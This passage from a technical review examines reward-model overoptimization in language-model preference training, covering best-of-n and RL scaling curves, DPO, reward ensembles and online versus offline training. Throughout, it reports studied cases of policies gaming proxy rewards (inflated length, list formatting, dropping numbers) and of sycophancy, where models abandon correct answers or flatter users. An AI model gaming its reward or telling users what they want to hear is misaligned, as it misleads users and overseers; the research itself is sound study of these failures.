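Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the improvement wears off ($\beta$ isn't the drift penalty of earlier formulas). The best-of-n curve has zero slope at its peak, $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would be at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 samples. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. They don't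 trust the reinforcement learning formula very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Picking answers by proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, and the true gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain:

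$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of every gain in proxy score is a gain in true reward, so true reward grows more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. True reward falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy changes, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after length has stopped helping.

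The decline therefore reflects the reward model's failure to generalize to new answers rather than new prompts, which weakens the claim that policies inherit its generalization. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both helped. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller one, so it didn't exploit the proxy faster.

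These models are small and old, and the experiment used another reward model to define the true reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with current models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, tested it on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers to each, and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached. This maximum grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. With clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation, compared with 72% to 80% for $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

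Such slow growth makes extra comparisons a weak remedy. Aouad and colleagues also prove a ceiling on the average gain in true reward:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the permitted drift from the starting policy, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. When $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data part of the ceiling by only 37%. The ceiling applies to any policy that learns from the comparisons, including one trained without a reward model.

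The proof assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers that weren't compared. Real networks do generalize to similar answers, so the theory leaves out the ability in dispute, even though its curve fits the experiments. In those experiments, answers were also only selected or reweighted from a fixed starting policy, and no policy was trained.

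### The same curve without a reward model

DPO overoptimizes even though it doesn't query a separate reward model, so those queries can't be the only cause of overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the drift penalty. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries.

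With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policies drifted further, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. With a weak penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. IPO overoptimized least, especially with the largest model.

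A finite set of comparisons doesn't determine what a policy should do with answers nobody compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, that are equally likely under the reference model, and the data contain two comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. DPO's loss is then lowest when the policy makes A and B equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time achieves this, but so does one that gives each of them 0.01% of the time and gives C, which nobody has judged, the remaining 99.98%. In a small artificial test with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

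An explicit reward model also has no data on C, so its score for C is a guess. A developer can inspect that guess, penalise it or retrain the reward model before it affects the policy, whereas in DPO the equivalent guess directly changes the policy's behaviour. The supervised fine-tuned policy avoids this problem because its training doesn't push it toward high scores.

### Stopping early and averaging several reward models

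The usual defence is to penalise drift from the starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same true reward at the same distance from the starting policy, so the penalty worked like stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Aouad and colleagues derive a stopping rule in which the permitted drift grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The rule needs a constant that their theory doesn't supply for real prompts.

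A second defence trains several reward models and combines their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, first showed how much such models can differ. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained a T5 language model five times and turned each copy into five reward models, changing only the random seed each time. The 25 reward models of a given size and task had almost the same accuracy on familiar pairs. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time. These differences grew as a policy trained against one of the models.

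Doing well on familiar pairs therefore doesn't settle how a reward model will treat new answers. Scores from different reward models can differ by a constant on each prompt, which makes the median of five raw scores meaningless. To combine the models, the researchers added a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

Averaging the scores of several reward models helped. The researchers tested this with best-of-n on Reddit summaries, using a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the judge. A single 3-billion-parameter reward model picked summaries that beat the fine-tuned policy's 85.3% of the time. Five reward models that shared a pretrained network reached 87.3%, and five with separate pretraining runs reached 90%. In reinforcement learning, true quality fell less often with separately pretrained reward models than with the alternatives.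 However, the researchers found more runs in which quality fell when they switched the judge to PaLM 2, a language model that wasn't trained on the comparisons.

Five pretraining runs take a lot of compute, so most later researchers have looked for combinations that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several, including many scoring layers on one shared network, sets of small add-on adapters, and averages of the parameters of several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the adapters and parameter averages combine only reward models that share a pretrained network, which are less diverse than reward models pretrained separately.

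Some errors remained even when the five reward models were pretrained separately, because all five made them. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the source. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Agreement among reward models is a good sign of accuracy near the training data, but far from that data they can all extend the same mistaken pattern.

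### Length and flattery

Length is the clearest case of a cue that a reward model picks up and a policy then exaggerates. People prefer slightly longer summaries in the Reddit data, but training against a reward model produced summaries far longer than the ones they had chosen. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) also reported longer outputs from RLHF. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) cites the same pattern in AlpacaFarm, a test bed for preference training, where the average answer grew from 278 characters after supervised fine-tuning to more than twice that after PPO.

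The fine-tuned policy didn't have this fault, but DPO policies do. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which answers kept getting longer during DPO training after quality had stopped improving. In their own tests, an answer's length alone predicted the policy's implicit reward better for smaller models, and better at every size when the drift penalty was strong. They suspect that a model relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or can't drift far from its starting point. Adding a length correction to DPO's objective affected quality but didn't stop it from falling, and may have made it fall faster.

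A preference for flattery is more serious because it can reward wrong answers. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users or praises them at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that optimizing answers against the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 increased two kinds of sycophancy, sycophantic feedback on users' work and mimicry of their mistakes. It also found that both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written answer that agreed with a user's false belief over one that corrected it. The reward model learned some of this preference from its labellers, so better generalization wouldn't remove that part.

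It is less clear that sycophancy starts there. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned correct answers when challenged. Another measured how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. A third measured excessive validation, evasive advice and acceptance of doubtful premises. The table gives the sycophancy score, in per cent, after each stage.

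| Test | Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned on examples | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
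| Flatters or avoids criticism | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Before preference training, the fine-tuned policies already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. The largest late increase, almost 12 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning after preference training.

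So sycophancy, unlike the length bias, was usually present in the fine-tuned policy before optimization. But the result doesn't rule out reward models as a source, because these developers used DPO or a similar method for preference training instead of optimizing against a separate reward model. In the Claude 2 experiment, which did optimize against one, sycophancy increased. Yang and colleagues add that much of the fine-tuning data came from larger language models that had been through preference training themselves, so the fine-tuned policies may have inherited some of their sycophancy from other reward models.

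The comparisons seem to favor agreement only modestly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in three public preference datasets, the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was the right response. From such data, a reward model could learn to reward agreement when the user is right, or simply to reward agreement. Optimizing a policy against the second rule would push it to agree with users even when they are wrong.

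Yang and colleagues recommend addressing flattery in the data for every training stage. In the three training recipes, supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the four datasets most associated with sycophancy in each model's internal representations were all fine-tuning datasets. They didn't train a model on cleaned data, so they haven't tested this remedy.

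### When judging is no easier than answering

Most arguments for reward models assume that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) and *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) report cases in which models are no better at choosing among answers than at producing them.

Li and colleagues' proof that choosing among samples helps covers only judges that are right more than half the time. If a policy is right 60% of the time, and its judge prefers the right answer in only 40% of pairs with one right and one wrong answer, choosing between two samples lowers the success rate to 55%. A judge could plausibly be this bad when it shares the policy's misconceptions, because the belief that led to the wrong answer also makes that answer look right.

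A language model judging its own answers is the judge most likely to lack information beyond the policy's, because the same network produces both the answer and the verdict. Training on enough labelled answers can give the judge information the policy lacks. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size barely beat guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data helped a lot, but making four passes over the same data didn't. The supervised fine-tuned policy could already write usable answers, so with few labels the reward model failed where the policy didn't. The threshold may depend on the setup. Gao and colleagues note that some of their other internal results contradicted it, and Razin, Lin and colleagues' explicit reward models ranked 75% of chat pairs correctly after training on 2,000 comparisons.

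A newer approach is to have the reward model reason in writing before it judges an answer, so that it can check a calculation or a claim instead of reacting to the answer as a whole. The critique-writing reward models in *RM-OPD* did well on mathematics, code and safety, which they had been trained on, but ranked only 61% of chat pairs correctly. Writing out reasons seems to help most where an answer has steps to check.

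### Accurate scores that are too close together

Conversely, a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give the policy almost nothing to learn from. This happens when the answers the policy is likely to write all get similar scores, because low reward variance, described earlier, slows training. Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers sampled from the policy. If two samples typically differ by 1, the variance is about 0.5, and if they differ by 0.2, it is about 0.02.

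This failure is specific to reward models. DPO learns from labelled pairs, so it does not use the score differences between its own samples, and supervised fine-tuning does not use scores.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* also shows where the variance comes from. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for one 2.8-billion-parameter policy, varying the share of prompts for which the compared answers came from the policy itself. For the other prompts, the answers came from the public dataset UltraFeedback. A strong reward model labeled all the comparisons.

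| Share of prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| The true reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

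Replacing three quarters of the comparisons nearly doubled the variance. It also made the reward model seven points more accurate on the policy's answers and only three points less accurate on the dataset's.

The true reward had less variance than any of the learned rewards. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, a policy trained on a learned reward model improved faster than one trained on the true reward. The advantage didn't last in longer runs.

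High variance in a reward model's scores doesn't help if the scores are wrong. Razin and colleagues also trained several policies against public reward models. The reward model with the largest variance for every starting policy produced the biggest rise in its own score but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. In the main experiment, the average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement in true reward best, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for variance alone.

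### Retraining the reward model on the policy's answers

Comparisons of the policy's own answers address both overoptimization and low variance, since they bring the reward model's training data back to the answers it has to score. Gao and colleagues worked out the benefit of doing this repeatedly. If a policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and the coefficients stay the same, the final true reward increases by

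$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Four rounds would therefore bring twice the benefit of two. The formula can't hold for very large $k$, and Gao and colleagues proposed it as a prediction without running the rounds. Adding rounds also doesn't fix the noise problem, because each new reward model has random errors of its own.

Fresh human labels for every round are expensive, so Lang and colleagues tried to do without them. They trained a reward model and a policy in the usual way on comparisons from AlpacaFarm, then had the policy write ten answers to each of a set of unlabelled prompts and grouped the answers with the same meaning. If the largest group was big enough, they took one of its answers as the winner and an answer from another group as the loser. They retrained the reward model on these artificial comparisons together with the human ones, and trained a new policy against it. In another version,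 they used no artificial comparisons and instead trained the reward model to represent two of the policy's answers to the same prompt in similar ways.

All the models had 7 billion parameters. On AlpacaFarm's 805 test prompts, a simulated judge compared each policy's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The supervised policy won 36.7% of the time, the PPO policy 46.8%, and the policy trained with artificial comparisons 50.2%. With human labels and human judges, their win rates were 44.3%, 55.1% and 57.4%. Retraining added about a third of PPO's original gain with the simulated judge and about a fifth with human labels and judges.

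On 805 prompts, chance can easily move the difference between two such win rates by two or three points. The artificial comparisons also gave better results on two smaller test sets, by three prompts out of 100 and four out of 80. The results are consistent in direction, but the evidence is weak and comes from one old model.

The method also reverses the roles that the claim assigns to the two models. Its labels rest on the assumption that a policy's most frequent answer is probably right, so the reward model learns from the policy's judgement. This can correct a reward model's errors on unusual answers. But it would reinforce a mistake that the policy makes most of the time, which only labels from outside the policy could correct.

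## How much of the training gain does this explain?

A reward model's ability to generalize can explain the gains from preference learning only if the policy learns from it. During training, the reward model can score new answers to prompts that people labelled, or answers to prompts that nobody labelled. Only the second requires it to generalize to new prompts. Offline training does neither, because it learns only from the labelled pairs.

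### Adding prompts that nobody labelled

Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, separated the two ways in a small simulation using contextual bandits, in which a prompt is a list of numbers, the policy chooses one of a few answers, and every answer has a known true reward. Three methods learned from the same comparisons. The first was DPO. The second trained a reward model and then trained the policy on the model's scores for every possible answer to the labelled prompts. The third did the same, but trained the policy on a larger set of unlabelled prompts.

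Their analysis splits a policy's shortfall from the best possible reward into three errors. The learned reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_r$. Training on a sample of prompts instead of all of them adds an error $\varepsilon_s$, and training on a sample of answers adds $\varepsilon_a$. Without a drift penalty, the bounds are

$$\text{labelled answers only: } 2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s + 2\varepsilon_a \qquad\qquad \text{all answers scored: } 2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s$$

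Each error counts twice because training can overestimate the selected policy and underestimate the best one. Scoring every answer removes $\varepsilon_a$, and extra prompts shrink $\varepsilon_s$. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that DPO does worse. They also assume that the reward model transfers to new prompts, because $\varepsilon_r$ is its largest error on any prompt and answer. If the reward model fails on unfamiliar prompts, $\varepsilon_r$ is large and the extra prompts can't reduce it.

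The experiments had two kinds of task. In the linear tasks, the prompt was a single number, there were four answers, and the true reward was a weighted sum of two features. The policy used either the same two features or different ones. In the neural task, the prompt was a list of 50 numbers, there were ten answers, and the reward model and policy were small neural networks. The table gives the shortfall from the best policy, so lower is better.

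| Task | Comparisons | DPO | Reward model, labelled prompts | Reward model, ten times as many prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same features | 20 | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, different features | 20 | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural | 50 | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

In the linear tasks, scoring more answers to the labelled prompts produced 83% and 93% of the total improvement over DPO. In the neural task, the unlabelled prompts produced 55% of the improvement, and most of their share came from the first doubling. With 100 unlabelled prompts, the shortfall was already 0.197.

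In the first row, the policy and the reward model can express the same functions, and the reference policy is uniform. Under Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorem, exact optimization should then give the same policy all three times, so the differences in that row are probably due to imperfect optimization.

The simulation shows that a reward model can help a policy on prompts it hasn't seen, but it doesn't include prompt shift, because the labelled, unlabelled and test prompts all came from the same distribution. It also scores every possible answer, which nobody can do for a language model.

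### Does the lead grow on unfamiliar prompts?

If policies inherit an advantage on new prompts from their reward models, they should lead other policies by more on those prompts than on familiar ones. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2024) measured this at each stage of training for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

For summarisation, they fine-tuned a model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with example summaries, trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons, and trained a policy against it with PPO. They also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones for both Reddit posts and news articles.

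Best-of-16 did best, PPO second and the fine-tuned policy worst on both Reddit posts and news articles. All three lost about the same number of points on news, so the gaps between them didn't grow. The reward model transferred well. Its ranking accuracy was 75.8% on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news summaries, so it kept 84% of its margin over random guessing. Kirk and colleagues think the whole drop in accuracy may be because people agree with each other less often about the news summaries. They attribute all of best-of-16's decline to the fine-tuned policy that wrote the summaries.

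In this case, the reward model transferred, but the policy trained against it did not visibly benefit. One likely reason is that PPO trained the policy only on Reddit posts, so the policy got no feedback from the reward model on news summaries.

The results for instruction following are more favourable to the claim. Kirk and colleagues tested AlpacaFarm's fine-tuned and PPO policies on three sets of instructions. One set resembled the training data, one (AlpacaEval) mixed instructions from several public datasets, and one had instructions with several steps that build on each other. PPO beat best-of-16, which beat the fine-tuned policy, on all three. From the first set to AlpacaEval, the three methods' scores fell about equally when GPT-4 compared their answers with reference answers, but in head-to-head comparisons PPO and best-of-16 each widened their lead over the fine-tuned policy by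 about 3.5 points. On the multi-step instructions, PPO's score fell much less than the other two.

This is the best evidence in the paper that a PPO policy's lead over a fine-tuned policy can grow as prompts become less familiar. It doesn't show why the lead grows, since the PPO policy also benefited from human comparisons that weren't used to train the fine-tuned policy. The experiment didn't include a policy trained directly on those comparisons. PPO policies also tend to write longer answers, which might help them with instructions that have several parts.

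PPO made the summaries less varied. For each of 500 posts, the researchers sampled 16 summaries and measured how much they differed in wording, in meaning, and in whether their sentences contradicted each other. After PPO, the summaries differed much less in wording and meaning, and about as much on the third measure. PPO also made summaries of different posts more alike, but the change was smaller. Best-of-16 used the same reward model but didn't make summaries of different posts more alike, so this narrowing comes from PPO's optimization. A stronger drift penalty made the policy worse and less varied.

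PPO reduces the variety of a policy's samples, which matters for anyone who wants to use a reward model both to train a policy and to choose among its samples. Cobbe and colleagues stopped fine-tuning their generator early because a verifier has little to choose from when the samples are too alike, and samples from a PPO policy would cause the same problem.

### When the reward comes from a rule

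*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that involve images. The policies trained with reinforcement learning did better on unfamiliar versions of the tasks. Swamy and colleagues mention this as one of the findings that fit the view that reward models generalize better than policies.

The rewards in that paper come from programmed checkers, which stay accurate on new versions of a task, so the paper isn't evidence about whether learned reward models generalize. It bears only on the third link, suggesting that a policy trained against a judge that stays accurate can carry some of the benefit to new prompts. A learned reward model would work as well only if it were as reliable as the checkers.

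The comparison is also with fine-tuning on demonstrations, so it addresses only the older of the two gains, not the advantage of online over offline preference training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* disputes even the result for demonstrations.

### The same comparisons, offline and online

The cleanest evidence on the online gain comes from the summarisation experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Swamy and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 117,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained the offline policy and the reward model that guided online DPO on the same set of about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o judged the summaries on 600 other posts, and each run was repeated with three random seeds.

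Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's. Chance can move a win rate on 600 posts by about two points, so this gap is too large to be noise. The gap stayed about the same as the number of comparisons fell.

Two controls show that the gain from online DPO doesn't come only from extra training steps or from using GPT-4o as the evaluator. The first compared a second pass of offline DPO with a round of online DPO that started from the offline policy and took the same number of training steps. The online round still gave the better policy. The second replaced the GPT-4o evaluation with the objective that both methods are meant to optimize, which combines fit to the human comparisons with a penalty for drift. A round of online DPO improved the offline policy on that measure too, so the offline policy was not the best available even by the standard it was trained on.

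Better generalization to new prompts should matter more when the policy trains on more of them. But as noted earlier, nearly tripling the training data with unlabelled posts hardly changed the win rate.

### Why extra prompts helped in one experiment and not the other

This seems to contradict the neural bandit result, where unlabelled prompts more than doubled the improvement over DPO. Several differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy.

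The bandit started with 50 prompts and the summarisation test with tens of thousands. The error from using a sample of prompts shrinks with the square root of their number. For a reward between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average is at most 0.07 with 50 prompts and 0.02 with 500. With 50,000 prompts it is at most 0.0022, and tripling them reduces it to 0.0013, so the extra posts could reduce the error very little. The bandit's results also level off after the first doubling.

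The bandit's policy network also started from scratch. It had to learn which answer suits each region of a 50-dimensional space, and it learned nothing about regions without prompts. A language model already trained on 117,000 posts with summaries can summarise a post it hasn't seen, and only needs to learn which kinds of summary people prefer. The linear bandits support this reading. Their policies have only two parameters, so they have little to learn from each new prompt, and the extra prompts cut the remaining shortfall by only about 5%.

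The added Reddit posts resembled the labelled ones, and the bandit's unlabelled prompts came from the same distribution as its labelled ones, so neither experiment used extra prompts of a new kind. The reward model's transfer should be most likely to matter on such prompts. A fair test of the claim would start with comparisons of Reddit summaries, use a reward model to label the policy's summaries of news articles, train the policy on those labels, and compare it with an offline DPO policy on other news articles.

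The closest existing results aren't encouraging. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, prompts from outside the reward model's own data often destabilised training. When Sun and colleagues added hard mathematics questions to training and scored the answers with a verifier trained on easy questions, one of their policies got worse at hard problems. Neither experiment included the comparison with offline DPO, and hard questions may be poor training material however the answers are scored.

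### Better transfer as a symptom

Swamy and colleagues found that reward models handle unfamiliar answers better than policies do. On held-out comparisons, their explicit reward model predicted people's choices best, the one that scores token by token without a reference came second, and DPO's implicit reward came last. The quality of their picks ranked in the same order when each chose among increasing numbers of samples from the fine-tuned policy and from the offline DPO policy.

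Even DPO's implicit reward improved results when used to choose among the DPO policy's own samples, so a policy can contain information about quality that its ordinary answers don't reflect. But the explicit reward model was much better at choosing.

The order on unfamiliar answers matched the existing order on familiar ones, so Swamy and colleagues don't accept better transfer as a root cause. They instead try to explain why the reward model learned the original task better. Their answer, described earlier, is that training through a reward model searches only among policies with simple rewards.

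Lin and colleagues' results don't fit this account well. Their explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate on familiar pairs, and the explicit ones were more accurate only on unfamiliar datasets. The two teams used different language models and tasks, which may explain the difference. But if Lin and colleagues are right about chat data, the reward model's advantage on unfamiliar chat data doesn't come only from being more accurate on familiar data.

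In the first of three tests of their own explanation, Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. A simple rule for judging summaries would produce this result, but so could noisy labels, because no model, however large, can predict choices that people make inconsistently.

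Second, they made generation easier by asking for two-word summaries and cutting the length limit from 53 tokens to five, which leaves almost no planning to do. On 6,000 test posts, online DPO improved on the offline policy by at most about one point.

Third, they made judging about as hard as writing by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with one particular reference summary. The online round gave no improvement, but a second pass of offline DPO gave a small one, so the policy still had room to improve.

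These two null results are the most persuasive part of the paper, because the hypothesis predicted them and they could have come out otherwise. But they also fit other theories. A reward model can hardly learn 93,000 separate reference texts, so its ROUGE-L scores were probably poor, and any theory in which online training depends on an accurate reward model predicts no gain from a poor one. The two-word test also changed the source of the data, since GPT-4o wrote and ranked the summaries. With so few tokens, the policy's answers can't differ much from those in the comparisons, so a theory based on response shift would also predict a smaller gap.

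The constant gap across dataset sizes is harder to use as evidence. If reward models do better because they need fewer examples, their advantage should shrink with more data. Swamy and colleagues reply that the reward model may keep learning more detailed rules as the data grows, each still simpler than the matching policy, and that the gap would close only with far more data than they had. That is possible, but it means this test couldn't have counted against their explanation.

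Li, Xu and Yu's bandits are harder to explain. Each answer is a single choice, and Swamy and colleagues expect judging and generating to be equally hard in that case. Yet in the neural task the reward model produced a much better policy than DPO, even on the labelled prompts alone. The reward network took an answer as input, while the policy network gave probabilities for all ten answers at once, so the two may have generalized differently from the 50 comparisons. If so, a difference in generalization can produce the gain without any planning.

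### Training on the policy's own answers

Tang and colleagues attribute the online gain to sampling from the current policy. They tested only on prompts from the training set. Both the preference model and the offline policy had learned from comparisons on those prompts, and online training still did better on all four datasets. Generalization to new prompts therefore can't explain any of that gain, which has to come from how the methods handle new answers to old prompts.

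The preference model was clearly more accurate than either the offline or the online policy at judging the new answers produced during an online run, although its accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the answers in the original comparisons. The policies and the preference model each had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter model supplied the true preferences. However, this preference model reads both answers together, which makes its task easier than that of a reward model that scores one answer at a time.

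Policies that ranked answers more accurately did not write better ones. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly. Online policies ranked slightly fewer than half correctly, no better than guessing, but wrote better answers. Among the offline runs, a policy's ranking accuracy had little relation to its win rate. So poor ranking doesn't explain why offline policies write worse answers. These results leave open whether a more accurate preference model trains a better policy, because the online policies learned from the preference model's judgements instead of their own.

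Another experiment tests that more directly by training an offline policy on every pair of answers saved from an online run, along with the preference model's labels. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. With the pairs shuffled, the policy did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets, but came close to the online result on the fourth, votes from Chatbot Arena.

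The shuffled data contained every judgement the preference model had made about new answers. If the model's ability to generalize explained the whole gain, the policy should have benefited from those judgements in almost any order, but timing mattered as well. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers only have to come from a policy close to the current one.

The team also tried better answers in the data. They replaced the offline pairs with excellent answers from the finished online policy and had the 11-billion-parameter model choose between them. Offline training on these pairs improved the fine-tuned policy only slightly. Pairs that resembled the starting policy's answers did help offline training.

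Comparisons between a policy's own answers can be more useful for training than comparisons between other models' answers, even if they contain no more information about people's preferences. Suppose a policy writes answer A 50% of the time, B 49%, and C and D 0.5% each. If training on a comparison that favours A over B triples the odds of A against B, A rises to about 75%. The same training on a comparison that favours C over D shifts only 0.25% of the policy's answers from D to C. Comparisons collected from other models may mostly involve answers that the policy rarely writes, like C and D.

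An experiment by Swamy and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They replaced the human comparisons, which cover summaries from many policies, with pairs written by the fine-tuned policy, and had GPT-4o choose the winners. On this data, online DPO starting from the fine-tuned policy only matched offline DPO, instead of outperforming it as usual. This was because both methods were training on the same policy's summaries and differed only in whether GPT-4o or a reward model trained on GPT-4o's choices had labelled them.

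In the next round, the reward model labelled new summaries from the offline DPO policy, and training on them improved the policy again. GPT-4o had never judged those summaries, so the reward model must have generalized to them. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a policy can benefit from its reward model's generalization, although the prompts were the same as before. The experiment has no second round labelled by GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how much worse the reward model's labels were for training than GPT-4o's would have been.

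Swamy and colleagues object that Tang and colleagues give no mechanism for their conclusion, since the labels on the new answers contain no information that wasn't already in the old comparisons. It's fair to ask for a mechanism, but the lack of one doesn't show that the effect is small. Swamy and colleagues' own two-round experiment is also easier to explain if sampling from the current policy matters.

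### Answers that the comparisons leave out

Tang and colleagues also found that the winning answers became less likely as training went on, most clearly in the offline runs. Some of the lost probability may go to answers that nobody has compared.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO need comparisons with wider coverage than online methods do, meaning comparisons that include more of the answers a policy could give. Without that coverage, offline methods can't effectively keep the policy near the reference model.

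In the earlier example with three equally likely answers, DPO's loss allowed a policy to give C, the answer nobody had judged, 99.98% of the time. Online training measures drift on the policy's own answers, so its penalty would increase if the policy shifted this way. If the reward model scores the three answers equally, the best policy under the penalised objective still gives each a third of the time. It would give C 99.98% of the time only if the reward model scored C about $9\beta$ above the others.

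The explanation requires only that the reward model not make a very large error on C, not that it generalize well. Under this explanation, online training would have an advantage even if the reward model had learned nothing about C.

In the later paper, Swamy, who worked on both, and his colleagues argue that coverage can't be the full explanation. Adding the missing penalty to DPO, measured on the policy's own samples, narrows the gap with online training but doesn't close it. SimPO, an offline method with no explicit penalty for leaving the reference model, does well on several benchmarks. In their own experiments, the online and offline runs used the same DPO loss, and so the same kind of penalty, yet the gap remained. This last argument is the strongest, although the online runs applied the penalty to the policy's own answers, which is where the theory expects it to work.

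*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) offers the rival explanation closest to the original claim. As Swamy and colleagues describe it, the argument is that the answers with the highest learned reward sometimes lie outside the comparisons, and that online training is better at reaching them. Suppose people always preferred the summary with more of a post's key points, and no summary in the data had more than three. A reward model could learn that more is better and give its highest score to a summary with five. Online training can find such a summary by sampling and then make it more common, while DPO has no example of one in its labelled pairs to learn from.

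If people really want five points, the policy has gained from the reward model's generalization, but if they find the summary cluttered, it has overoptimized. Swamy and colleagues themselves point out that the argument assumes reward models generalize better than policies, and that the evidence on overoptimization suggests neither generalizes very well.

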